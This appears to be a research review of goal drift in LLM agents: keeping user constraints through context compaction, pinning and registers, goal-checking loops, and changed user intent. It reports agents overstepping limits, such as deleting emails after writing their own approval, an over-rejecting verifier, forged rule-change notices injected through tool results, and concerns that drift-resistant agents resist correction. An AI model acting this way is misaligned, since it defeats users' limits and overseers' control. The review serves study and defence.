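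Ordinary reminders can help a constraint survive compaction. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summarisation prompt, retention in the tool-use records was 36% when the constraint came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Repeating the constraint also raised retention, mostly over the first ten repetitions. With a different summarisation prompt, putting "This is an important constraint" before the instruction also raised retention, from 9.1% to 22.0%.

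An agent's own restatements can work in the same way. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the inserted constraints, but it preserved 17.5% of those in the coding agents' original instructions. Wang and colleagues noticed that the agents had repeated some of these original constraints while working, which left copies in the recent turns. If the parser agent rewrote its to-do list at step 34, including the folder limit, the summary at step 35 would be more likely to contain that limit.

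### Pinning the rule

A harness can avoid relying on the summariser altogether by keeping the rule out of the text to be summarised. Chen calls this constraint pinning, and it works as follows:

1. The harness copies the rules from the conversation into a separate store.
2. When the context grows too long, the summariser compresses the history but can't alter the store.
3. The harness adds the stored rules, word for word, to the new context.
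4. The harness checks that the new context still contains the substance of the rules, and it repeats steps 2 to 4 at every later compaction.

With pinning, the violation rate after compaction fell from 30% to 0%, and it was 0% for all seven models. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. The harness adds it once per compaction, so it uses far fewer tokens than a reminder every ten steps.

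An agent that refused everything would also get a perfect score, so Chen tested seven permitted actions that resembled the forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or making a purchase below the spending limit. Three models completed 99% of these actions when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the full, uncompacted history, and they refused the rest. Pinning therefore didn't make the agents refuse more permitted actions, and the difference between the conditions was about seven refusals out of 84 attempts each.

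Two simpler methods also brought violations to zero. One is to put the rule in the system prompt, provided the harness doesn't compact it. This suits a company that runs an agent, but users who state a limit in conversation usually can't edit the system prompt. The other is to keep the oldest turn and the most recent ones and discard the middle. This protects an instruction in the first message, but not one the user adds at step 30.

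For the parser agent, the harness would do best to pin the entire request: "Fix the date bug in `parser`. Don't change anything outside that folder." It is barely longer than the limit alone, and pinning it all protects the goal from the kind of inflation seen in the rollback task. It also means nobody has to decide which part of the request counts as a rule.

Chen notes that pinning works only for rules the harness can quote, which excludes anything the user only implied, and forged changes to the rules can sometimes defeat pinning. It also protects only what the harness has stored, as in Saha's audit experiment.

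### A register of constraints

Wang and colleagues automated the first step, which is to find the rules and store them. After every user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, decides whether the message contains an instruction that should apply to later turns. It also sees the agent's previous reply, so that it can interpret a message such as "do that going forward", and the list of constraints found so far, so that it doesn't add duplicates. Most messages contain no such instruction, and the model then adds nothing. At compaction, the harness puts the list after the summary:

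$$\hat{H}_E^t = C(H^t) \oplus S^t$$

Here $H^t$ is the history up to turn $t$, $C(H^t)$ is its summary, $S^t$ is the register of constraints, and $\oplus$ means that the second text follows the first. The main agent and the summariser are unchanged.

The register caught 90.3% to 95.1% of the inserted constraints. To test whether this changed behaviour, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, only one of which respected the constraint. Choosing at random would score about 50%.

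| What the model read before choosing | Tool-use records | Research records | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary only | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Summary followed by the register | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

In the second row, the constraint was in the context word for word, but the model still chose the wrong response in about 30% to 40% of cases. The constraint may have been too far back in the context. The model may also have imitated the replies that came after the constraint. The researchers had added the constraint to finished records, so those replies were written without it, and a model that copied them would often break it.

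The last row shows that a constraint placed just before the decision has a strong effect, as premise 2 predicts. It doesn't test restating alone, though, because the summary also replaced about 100,000 tokens of history with a few hundred. Removing the old replies may have helped as much as moving the constraint.

The register may also miss limits like the one the parser user set. Its instructions tell the small model to keep only what would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases. "Don't change anything outside that folder" could easily count as part of the current job and be left out. The model caught constraints on actions least often of any type, at 88.2%, compared with 97.1% for preferences such as using metric units. Pinning the original request would preserve the limits stated there, and the register could add constraints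 from later messages.

Wang and colleagues describe how entries are added to the register but not how they are removed. If the parser user extended the job to `reports` at step 30, the old folder limit would presumably stay on the list and contradict the new request. They measured how many constraints the register caught, but not how many ordinary instructions it mistakenly kept.

### Why restating the rule did not stop every deletion

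In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested a single reminder. They used the same 20 summaries and five phrases, but the first user message after compaction also included the instruction not to act. The agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. Pinning also restores a lost rule after compaction, but it left no violations in Chen's main experiment.

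Much of the difference probably comes from grading. Chen's episodes end with a single tool call, made soon after the agent has read the pinned rule. The inbox sessions could continue until the context reached 100,000 tokens again, and one deletion at any point made the whole session a violation. Even a very reliable agent will fail occasionally if it has enough chances. With a 0.3% risk at each of 50 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

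$$1 - 0.997^{50} \approx 0.14$$

The 50 decisions are an assumption, but the 0.3% is realistic. In another test by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b could write any response or call any tool, and it complied 99.7% of the time when the constraint came right after the summary. At that rate, Chen's 189 pinned episodes would produce about half a violation on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The two findings could therefore reflect about the same reliability per decision.

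The reminder also came only once, so by the end of a session, tens of thousands of tokens of email could separate it from the next decision. Chen's agents never had to remember the pinned rule across that much text.

The inbox instruction was also more ambiguous than a ban on emailing outsiders, which plainly rules out sending a contract to an outside lawyer. It applied only until the user told the agent to act, and an agent could mistake the user's repeated "Keep going" for approval. In one failed session, the agent wrote an approval-like statement itself and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same reply, eventually deleting eight emails.

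The summaries may have made this worse. In an example from the paper, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder not to act doesn't correct that description, so the agent reads both a task that requires deletions and an instruction to hold off. Chen's agents faced less of this conflict because the final request fully described the task, so they didn't have to rely on the summary for it.

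Finally, the inbox result comes from one model, and Chen's from seven others. The timing of the 13 violations would help to choose between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. Late deletions would suggest that the reminder's effect had weakened or that the risk had added up over many decisions, while early ones would point to the summary or the ambiguous "Keep going."

Each explanation suggests a different improvement. Pinning the user's full request would correct the description of the task, and repeating the instruction before each deletion would keep it recent in the context. Neither would guarantee that the agent complied. A delete tool that could not run until the user approved the list would have prevented the deletions in all 43 sessions, whatever the summary contained.

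## Checking actions against the goal

A delete tool can wait for approval because software can recognise a deletion. But if an agent is fixing a date bug and starts working on the test runner, deciding whether another step there still helps to fix the bug requires comparing the step with the goal. The comparison is only useful if its result changes what the agent does next.

### Stating, judging and acting

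To keep to a goal, an agent must be able to state it, judge whether an action serves it, and act on that judgement. Suppose the parser agent writes at step 38: "My task is to fix the date bug in `parser` without changing anything outside that folder. The last failing test gets its dates in the wrong order from `reports`, so I'll swap them there." The agent states its goal correctly but never checks whether `reports` is outside `parser`, so it makes the edit. In a worse version, it checks, writes that `reports` is off limits, and edits it anyway.

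This agent can already state its goal, so it needs a check on whether the edit serves that goal rather than a reminder. If the agent correctly judges that the edit doesn't serve the goal and makes it anyway, only a harness that can refuse the edit will help. Some newer models failed in this way in the trading simulation, where they named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that can write a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when carrying it out itself. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures a version closer to drift, in which a model judges whether a task needs an external tool, then calls it or doesn't. The gap is the share of cases with a right judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a right action. On tasks that all needed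 a tool, the gap was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the thinking version. Thinking helped mostly by getting the model to act on judgements that were already right. But these errors were failures to call a tool, whereas an agent that edits `reports` does too much, so thinking may be less effective at closing that gap.

### Who checks, when, and what follows

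| Kind of check | What it reads | When it runs | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own question | Its whole context, including its past actions | Usually before every action | The agent may choose another action, but nothing forces it to |
| A second model | The goal and some or all of the run | At every update, after certain events, or when the agent claims to be finished | The harness passes on advice, sends the work back or returns to an earlier point |
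| A test in code | The proposed tool call, or the state of the files | Before a tool call, or when the agent tries to finish | The harness refuses the action or keeps the run going |

Code is the obvious choice for enforcing the folder limit, and it can also run the tests and list the changed files when the agent tries to finish. It can't judge whether a 20th repair to the test runner is still worthwhile. A second model can at least try, and it doesn't have to read the whole history that may have led the agent away from its goal. Having the agent ask itself is the easiest check to set up, but the agent answers with all of that history in its context.

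### Reflecting on the goal before every action

In ReAct, the standard loop of thoughts and actions, a thought usually plans the next action. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead instructs the model to first "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" and then act. An agent that has to put a spray bottle on a toilet might write in ReAct that it has found the bottle and should take it next. In ReflAct, it would write that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to placing it on the toilet.

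The researchers also tested what each part of such a sentence contributes. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and varied only what it wrote before acting.

| Text before each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| The current state | 28.4% |
| A plan for the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% |
| The state and the goal | 29.9% |
| The state, the goal and a plan for the next action | 39.6% |
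| The state in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% |

Writing out the goal before every action did not help. The model completed 28 tasks when it did this and 29 when it wrote nothing. Relating its situation to the goal roughly doubled its success rate compared with ReAct, and judging where it stood seems to be what helped. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recitation alone keeps an agent on task, though it comes from one small model on short tasks, where the model may not have been losing track of the goal.

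Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a thought determines the action that follows it. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote a thought first, the average entropy of its choice of action, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 1.23 to 0.30. In one example, replacing the thought with a wrong one made wrong actions more likely, so a thought written just before a decision can mislead the agent as well as help it.

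The gains were smaller for larger models. GPT-4o rose from 85.1% to 93.3% on the household tasks and Llama 3.1 70B from 81.3% to 83.6%. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Verify-Backtrack Loop* and found almost exactly the same improvement for GPT-4o. They also tested ReflAct on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. ReflAct did worse than ReAct in three of six comparisons there. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.1% with ReAct and 48.7% with ReflAct on the harder set of tasks.

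In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to request $13 from Stacy through the payment app Venmo. The agent using ReflAct reflects on the goal at every step, but after logging in and finding Stacy, it sends her money instead of requesting it.

### Putting a rule into code

*MetaAct* (2026) compares ways of applying the same rule to an agent. Stating the rule in the prompt left violations largely unchanged. Sending the agent a message when it triggered the rule raised task performance by 5.65 points but did not prevent every violation. When code blocked the forbidden action, the violation rate fell to 0.010 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and to zero in a simulator of science experiments.

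These rates are low partly because the researchers audited the runs with the same code that had blocked the actions. If the code expressed the rule badly, the audit would miss the same violations. For example, a check that compares paths with the word `parser` might allow an edit to `old_parser`, and the audit would then not count that edit as a violation. The comparison with the prompt is still informative, because the agent kept breaking the rule even though the prompt stated it.

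### Verified progress and memory

Code can also check whether the job is finished. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested this with goals that contain a number, such as finding 100 files or other items in a software project that match a description. The agent searches the project and submits items, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. Let $D_t$ be the set of distinct items submitted by step $t$, and let $V(x)$ be 1 if item $x$ is valid and 0 otherwise. The agent succeeds if

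$$|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}| \ge N$$

before it runs out of steps, where $N$ is the number requested. Submitting the same valid item twice adds nothing to the count. The researchers kept the individual items fairly easy to find, so that failures would mostly come from losing track of the job.

In the main comparison, gpt-4.1 attempted 36 such tasks with targets from 10 to 100. It completed 30.6% without help and 38.9% with a verifier-only version of the harness, which blocked any attempt to finish before the count was complete. The 95% interval for this gain runs from −2.8 to 22.2 percentage points, so the verifier may have had no effect.

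Refusing to let the agent stop could help few of the unaided runs, because only three of the 36 had stopped early. Another 22 had run out of steps, many of which the agent had spent resubmitting the same items. gpt-5.4 stopped early in 21 of 36 runs, but the same block brought only two more successes because the agent carried on and mostly submitted duplicates. Like the `/goal` commands, a final check on the parser agent would never run while the agent was busy with the test runner.

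A memory of which search pages the agent had already seen raised gpt-4.1's success rate to 44.4%. The full progress controller, which also filters out duplicate submissions, keeps the verified count, and holds a buffer of documents the agent has found but not yet submitted, reached 72.2%. Page memory and the duplicate filter without the buffer did no better than page memory alone. The full controller beat that combination by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 13.9 to 41.7).

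A memory of visited pages shows the agent where it has been, but not which finds counted, how many remain, or which promising ones it hasn't used. The controller has this information and acts on it, for instance by replacing an empty submission with a search of the next unread page. Cai and colleagues conclude that the decisive part is progress state that matches what the verifier accepts. However, the buffer seems to do some of the agent's work as well as keep its records. The 72.2% is a result for the model and the controller together, as the researchers acknowledge when they call such repairs visible assistance.

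The controller made less difference for a stronger model. With a general memory of its earlier actions and observations, gpt-5.4 completed 72.2% of the tasks, close to the 77.8% it reached with the controller in the same setup. The much weaker gpt-4.1-mini completed 5.6% with that memory and 72.2% with the controller. In a second set of tasks, where each item needed a small edit or answer that passed a check, the verifier-only harness completed none of the 24 backlogs with any of the three models. A controller that also kept a list of pending and finished items completed 25% to 50% of them.

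The researchers also tried replacing the controller with a checklist prompt, which told Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with gpt-5.4 to keep track of accepted items, duplicates, searched pages and the number remaining. With or without the checklist, both agents completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 and three of nine with a target of 100. With only nine tasks per group, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The checklist also gave the agents no new ability, since they could already ask for their verified count at any time.

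For the parser agent, the harness could report the number of failing tests as well as the list of changed files. Tracking progress this way requires a verifier that can evaluate unfinished work, and many goals, such as writing a clear report, have none.

### Checking the current goal and the final goal

A step may serve the agent's current subgoal even when that subgoal no longer serves the task. The Verify-Backtrack Loop therefore keeps a stack of goals, with the user's instruction at the bottom and the agent's current goal at the top. For the parser agent, the stack at step 18 might be, from bottom to top, "Fix the date bug", "Reproduce the bug" and "Repair the test runner".

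A separate call to the same model checks the top goal whenever it changes, after a failed action, and after an action that materially changes the situation. The call has to settle two things, whether the top goal contributes to the user's instruction and whether the agent can pursue it yet. The answer leads to one of these moves:

- If the top goal is complete, the harness removes it and the agent returns to the goal below.
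- If it doesn't contribute to the instruction, the harness drops it and checks the goal below before the agent acts again.
- If it contributes but something is missing, such as a login, the harness puts the missing step on top of the stack.
- Otherwise the agent carries on.

After two failures in a row on the same goal, the harness makes another call to diagnose the cause. Depending on the diagnosis, it adds a missing step, lets the agent retry, or returns to the goal below. It never undoes what the agent has already done.

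The loop outperformed ReAct and ReflAct with all three models on every benchmark, but the margin varied widely. On the harder AppWorld tasks, switching from ReAct to the loop raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 8.6% to 30.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 56.1% to 60.0%, and GPT-4o's only from 30.2% to 31.7%. Removing either the check or the diagnosis could make the loop worse than ReAct. On the ordinary AppWorld tasks, GPT-4o scored 48.8% with ReAct and 50.0% with the full loop, but 44.1% without the check and 39.3% without the diagnosis.

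These gains are only weak evidence that checking goals prevents drift. Depending on the model and the difficulty, the harness added a missing step in 34% to 94% of AppWorld runs and went back to an earlier goal in only 4% to 27%. The published prompts also support this reading, because they are used to check whether the agent can attempt the top goal now and what is missing, while the controller infers from other signals that a goal no longer fits. Much of the benefit probably came from noticing missing logins. In the Stacy example, the loop requested the money correctly, but Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that its diagnosis detected the mix-up between requesting and sending.

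The loop also checks goals, not individual actions. "Make the last test pass" serves the user's instruction, so the parser agent could pass the check at step 38 and then edit `reports`. The loop suits the runaway test runner better, because each repair changes the files and could trigger a new check. But the model would have to decide by step 45 that a goal it accepted at step 18 was no longer worthwhile, and nothing about "Repair the test runner" would look wrong.

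### Returning to the last aligned steps

Once a check has found drift, the harness has to decide where to resume. El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small model to make this decision. An outside detector first flags a step where the agent may have left its task. The small model then works backwards from there:

1. It judges whether the step was aligned with the task.
2. If the step had drifted, it lists any changes the agent made to the outside world, looks up the documentation of the apps involved and judges whether those changes are reversible.
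3. It moves one step back and repeats this until it finds several aligned steps in a row, since a drifting agent can briefly return to its task.
4. If the agent only read things while it was off course, the harness cuts the message history back to before the drift and restarts the agent from there. If the agent changed anything, the harness stops and sends a report to a human.

Unlike a reminder, cutting back the history removes the off-course steps that the agent might otherwise imitate.

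The researchers tested this on 40 AppWorld tasks by planting an instruction for a different task in the agent's history. Without recovery, GPT-4o completed none of them. It completed 27.5% when the trained two-billion-parameter model handled recovery, 32.5% when GPT-4o handled recovery itself, and 35.3% when there was no drift. These percentages correspond to 11, 13 and about 14 tasks, so the differences are small. The untrained version of the small model recovered nothing.

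In a harder version, the planted text stayed in the environment, for example in a mailbox the agent would read again, so the recovery model also had to write a warning. GPT-4o then completed 35.0% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% without drift. GPT-4o-mini completed only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without drift, and often failed because it didn't use the warning.

The test leaves out the hardest part, recognising drift, because the detector's flag came from outside. An order to do an unrelated task is also much easier to recognise as a departure than continued work on a test runner that no longer needs repair. The procedure never inspects the steps after the flagged one, so the harness would have to halt the agent there. The parser agent's drift consists of edits that version control could undo in seconds, but this framework would call a human whether the agent had rewritten the runner for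 27 steps or changed one line in `reports`. El Hamraoui and colleagues plan to have later versions reverse such changes automatically.

### Learning when to intervene

A check that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If a second model wrongly objects to 2% of good actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 good steps is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$. The 2% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why the timing of an intervention matters as well as its content.

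Shen and colleagues trained a steering model to learn this timing. After each of the agent's actions, the model reads the user's question and the history and predicts "yes" or "no" on whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. This takes about 0.3 seconds. If the probability of "yes" is high enough, the model reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note of one to three sentences. The agent sees the note only for its next action, so notes can't accumulate in the context as repeated reminders do.

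To find out which moments matter, the researchers returned to points in earlier runs, tried several notes at each and let the agent continue. The priority of a point $s$ is

$$q(s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left|\bar R_{s,j} - b_s\right|$$

where $\bar R_{s,j}$ is the average final score after the $j$-th note, $b_s$ is the average score without a note, and $G$ is the number of notes, which was four. The model learns to rank points by this priority and to write notes that beat $b_s$. Because of the absolute value, a point where notes tend to do harm ranks as high as one where they help, so good timing is only useful if the notes are good too.

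Without supervision, an agent running Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.7 on seven sets of search questions. The score measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. The table shows the agent's averages when Qwen3-8B supervised it in different ways.

| Supervision by Qwen3-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before the first action | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| A check of the final answer, with up to three rejections | 41.6 | 44.9 |
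| Notes during the run, about one per task | 44.5 | 49.4 |

An untrained check at the end made the answers slightly worse than no check. Notes during the run helped most, and training more than tripled their benefit. With the most frequent notes, the trained model raised the score by 17.1 points.

Part of this gain may have little to do with drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent and was prompted to be specific, for example by naming the exact search query to run. It was also trained to produce better answers, whether or not the agent had drifted from the question. A larger gain from more frequent notes would fit with the supervisor also doing some of the searching through the agent.

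The paper also gives an example of a verifier causing a run to fail. In a team of agents, a planner divides up a question, two searchers look for evidence, a verifier reviews it and a summariser writes the answer. The searchers' answers already satisfy the task, but the verifier keeps rejecting them and making the team revise, which can turn a successful run into a failed one. Shen and colleagues count this as goal drift by the verifier, because it now aims to admit only answers beyond doubt instead of helping the team answer the question. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

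Their experiments with the same kind of team show that more checking can do more harm. An untrained steering model that could add notes or send work back lowered the average score by 1.0 point when it intervened on about a quarter of the turns. When it had to intervene at every handoff between agents, the score fell by 7.1 points and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the model raised the score by 5.3 points when it intervened at every handoff, and tasks took 11.9 turns. A developer without a trained supervisor would do better to enforce the folder limit in code and call a second model only for a specific reason, such as when the agent has spent ten steps on the test runner without a new result for the date bug.

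## How restating the goal can go wrong, and what it costs

Premise 3 is that the restated text is the right goal. In the parser job, this stops being true at step 30, when the user extends the work to `reports`. If the harness keeps copying the original request, its reminder at step 40 comes after the user's correction, and that later position favours the outdated goal.

### A goal the user has changed

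*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models keep up with changes to a request. It studies "intent drift", in which parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the result. This is almost the opposite of goal drift, because the agent holds on to something it should have dropped.

Their benchmark, INTENTFLUX, starts from tasks that can be graded automatically, such as coding problems and database queries. The researchers split each task into separate requirements, and a simulated user reveals and changes them over a conversation. If $G_t$ is the set of requirements in force after $t$ changes, the next change takes one of three forms:

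$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Add}(g):&\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\}\\
\text{Delete}(g):&\quad G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\}\\
\text{Replace}(g, g'):&\quad G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}
\end{aligned}$$

For example, the user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another. The researchers included a requirement that would later be withdrawn only if obeying it would change the grade. The real task is the set of requirements left after the last change, and the user never restates that set as a whole.

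Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of obsolete items per conversation rose from about 1.6 to 4.7. The conversations also grew from 13 to 37 turns on average, so this comparison can't separate the effect of obsolete items from the effect of length.

A second test mostly separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of changes to the task. On 125 tasks, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when it received the final task in one message. It scored 0.734 when the user followed that message with many turns confirming that nothing had changed, and 0.469 when the same number of turns contained changes. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, but it explains all of the loss on the 21 school mathematics problems, where both long versions scored 0.667.

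Stronger models had the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks it received in one message and 18% of the tasks in the hardest conversations. Success rates for all eight models in this comparison fell by at least 34 percentage points between the two conditions.

The researchers then tried restating the current goal. In their harness, STATEFORGE, a tracker model updates a list of active requirements after every user message. It deletes withdrawn requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. The harness inserts the list between the conversation history and the user's latest message.

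| What Qwen3.5-122B received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, compressed by a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation and the tracker's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| Only the final requirements, in one message | 0.778 |

The list recovered about a quarter of the loss. Compressing the conversation did not help, perhaps because a summary can include both an old requirement and its replacement without making clear which one applies.

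In the fourth row, the restatement was correct, complete and recent, yet the score was 0.229 below the one-message score. GPT-4o had a similar shortfall in the recap test by Laban and colleagues. So even if premise 3 holds, an obsolete conversation can reduce performance while it remains in the context. The model might be imitating its earlier answers or mixing up old and new requirements, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these. In the tool-use tasks, models often used the new value but put it in the wrong field, which is a different mistake from keeping the old value.

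A poor restatement can probably do more harm than none. In a rerun that varied the size of the tracker, the model that writes the restatement, the agent scored 0.428 with a tracker of 122 billion parameters, 0.399 with 9 billion, 0.312 with 4 billion and 0.156 with 2 billion. The rerun did not test the agent with only the conversation, but its earlier score of 0.367 in that condition suggests that the smallest tracker misled it. Simple recaps that used the same number of model calls and tokens scored 0.403 and 0.441. Neither score was statistically distinguishable from the full method's. An elaborate record may therefore be unnecessary if the model that writes the restatement can follow the user's changes.

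The user can also restate the goal. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 100 tasks where the agent acted through tools, for instance to arrange a delivery. The average score, which gave partial credit for meeting some of the requirements, was 0.697 when the user gave the final task directly and 0.594 when the user changed it along the way. When the user ended by repeating the whole final request, the score was 0.720. The agent fully completed 19% of tasks in all three cases, so restating the request helped it meet more requirements but not complete more tasks.

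For the parser job, the harness could quote the original request and the message from step 30, in order, with a note that the second takes precedence. This avoids a tracker's mistakes, but the model still has to combine the two messages. After many changes, a single updated request that the user has approved would be safer.

### Half of an instruction

An up-to-date reminder can still leave out part of the instructions. If the harness repeats "Fix the date bug" every ten steps, the context at step 45 contains the goal five times and the folder limit once. If repetition gives an instruction more influence, the reminder strengthens the goal relative to the limit. This may make the edit in `reports` more likely, because that edit serves the goal.

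None of the experiments covered here repeats one half of an instruction and measures compliance with the other half. The closest evidence comes from summaries. When Chen cut the maximum length of a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A one-line reminder of the goal is also a very short summary, so similar losses are likely when a harness has a model write one.

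There is weak evidence that an incomplete restatement can be worse than no rule at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the forbidden action in 16 of 27 episodes (59%) after a compaction and in 10 of 27 (37%) when it had never received the rule. Chen's explanation is that the summary makes the pending task look normal while dropping the rule. But the difference could easily be chance, and across all seven models violations were less common after compaction than when there had never been a rule.

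Repeating the user's exact words avoids this loss. A long list of rules isn't necessarily a problem either. Chen pinned the relevant rule along with 15 irrelevant ones and recorded no violations in 60 trials.

### A goal that someone has forged

If an agent obeys any text presented as the current goal, an attacker can supply such a text. Chen tested this with three models and five company rules, in 60 trials per condition. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 50% of trials without pinning and in none with it. With pinning in place, a false notice that the rule no longer applied, hidden in a tool result that the harness then summarised, raised the rate only to 2%. A false claim of operator authority in the recent, unsummarised part of the conversation raised it to 17%.

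Chen then labelled the pinned rule as coming from the operator and not changeable by conversation or tool results. The violation rate fell only to 10%. The two rates correspond to about ten and six violations, so the test shows only roughly how much the label helped, but the label clearly did not solve the problem. The model receives genuine and forged updates as text in the same context and can't reliably tell them apart. Chen concludes that operators need a trusted channel outside that text.

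For the parser agent, such a channel could be a list of permitted folders that only the user can change and that the harness enforces. A forged message might still lead the agent to attempt an edit in `reports`, but the edit would fail.

Labels like Chen's could also block genuine changes. If a label says that conversation can't change the rule, an agent that obeys it would refuse when the user extends the job to `reports` at step 30. Chen tested only false updates, so the size of this problem is unknown. The harness could avoid it by processing the user's change itself and replacing the stored text, so the model wouldn't have to check whether the change really came from the user.

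Anthropic's Claude app has a partial safeguard against forged reminders. The April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* tells the model that Anthropic never sends reminders that reduce the model's restrictions, and warns that users can add text to their own messages that falsely claims to come from Anthropic. The model can therefore be suspicious of any reminder that loosens a restriction, whoever wrote it. But the rule doesn't protect against a forged reminder that adds restrictions, which could stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

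### An agent that is harder to correct

Menon and colleagues raise a broader concern about making agents resistant to drift. They argue that deception and manipulation by agents are currently less dangerous because agents can't pursue a goal steadily over long contexts. A drift-resistant agent could, and it might also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

This argument comes from the paper's introduction rather than its measurements, and the paper's goal-reversal test gives it little support. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which resisted drift well, also accepted the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B, which drifted more, did not. At least in that simulation, models could hold to the current goal and still accept a new one. But the new goal was an ordinary trading objective, which gave the models no obvious reason to resist, so the test provides little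 evidence about an agent that tries to avoid correction.

The concern also applies less to reminders than to training an agent to be persistent, because people who control the harness can change or delete a reminder. Recitation gives them less control because the agent writes the text. If the parser agent writes "finish the test runner" in its to-do file, that mistake can survive a compaction and return each time it opens the file. Keeping the user's request in a separate place that the agent can't edit would at least preserve something to correct the to-do file against.

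### Unwanted effects of an accurate reminder

Users also disliked reminders in Anthropic's app. *System Prompts* lists a `long_conversation_reminder`, meant to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message, and Claude should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. Unlike the reminders for the parser agent, it restates the provider's instructions rather than the user's goal.

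The reminders drew complaints in 2025. *The long conversation problem*, a fiercely critical opinion piece in UX Magazine, says they told the model to stop calling users' ideas valuable or interesting, to look for flaws in users' thinking and to watch for symptoms of mental illness. It describes a shift from enthusiastic collaboration to coldness, and objects that users could read the instructions in the model's displayed reasoning. The article doesn't compare conversations with and without the reminders, so it can't show how often the tone changed or whether the reminders caused the change.

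There is a reasonable case for some of these instructions. The 2026 system prompt also asks Claude to stay alert to signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality, because some problems become clear only as a conversation develops. But length is a poor trigger for this reminder, because long conversations are also normal for someone editing a novel, where the reminder is irrelevant. Telling the model to ignore an irrelevant reminder helps only if the model judges relevance well, and it may judge the reminder relevant because it appeared recently.

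A general warning such as "Be careful with edits" could also make the parser agent hesitate over the edit it needs to make. The folder limit is more specific, and Chen found that pinning specific rules did not make agents refuse more permitted actions.

### Do models get used to reminders?

People learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant, and developers often assume that models do too. Bui gives this as a reason for capping reminders in OPENDEV. Brilliantov and colleagues spaced their messages about idle hardware at least five minutes apart to avoid crowding the session. Neither source measures whether an agent responds less to a reminder when it is repeated.

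*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports on months of software development with LLMs. The system inserted a warning about outdated claims into roughly four in five of the prompts where someone wanted to build, investigate or decide something. The warning was so rarely useful that readers skimmed it, and the developers added relevance filters and a limit on repeats. But those readers included the human developer as well as the agent, and the evidence comes from an operations log rather than a controlled test.

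Nobody appears to have measured habituation in agents directly, but some of the earlier results seem to be evidence against a strong version of it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B kept using a count that appeared before every message. But that count was useful every time, so the result doesn't rule out habituation to reminders that rarely matter.

Imitation could also produce something that looks like habituation. Each time an agent ignores a reminder, the history gains an example of ignoring one, and the agent may copy it. If so, the number of earlier reminders would matter less than how the agent responded to them. Researchers could test this by giving an agent its fifth reminder after it had followed or ignored the previous four, in otherwise matched histories. If the agent responds equally well in both cases, imitation is not the explanation. The effect of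 repetition would need a separate test, comparing, say, one earlier reminder with 20.

### The cost in tokens

Suppose a run has 200 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. Without caching, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{200} 1{,}000\,k = 1{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 20.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

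If the harness adds a 50-token reminder at every step and keeps every copy, the model reads one copy at the first step and 200 at the last. Over the 200 steps, the reminders add 1.005 million tokens, or 5% of the total when each step adds 1,000 tokens. If the harness keeps only the latest copy, the model reads 50 extra tokens per step, or 10,000 in total.

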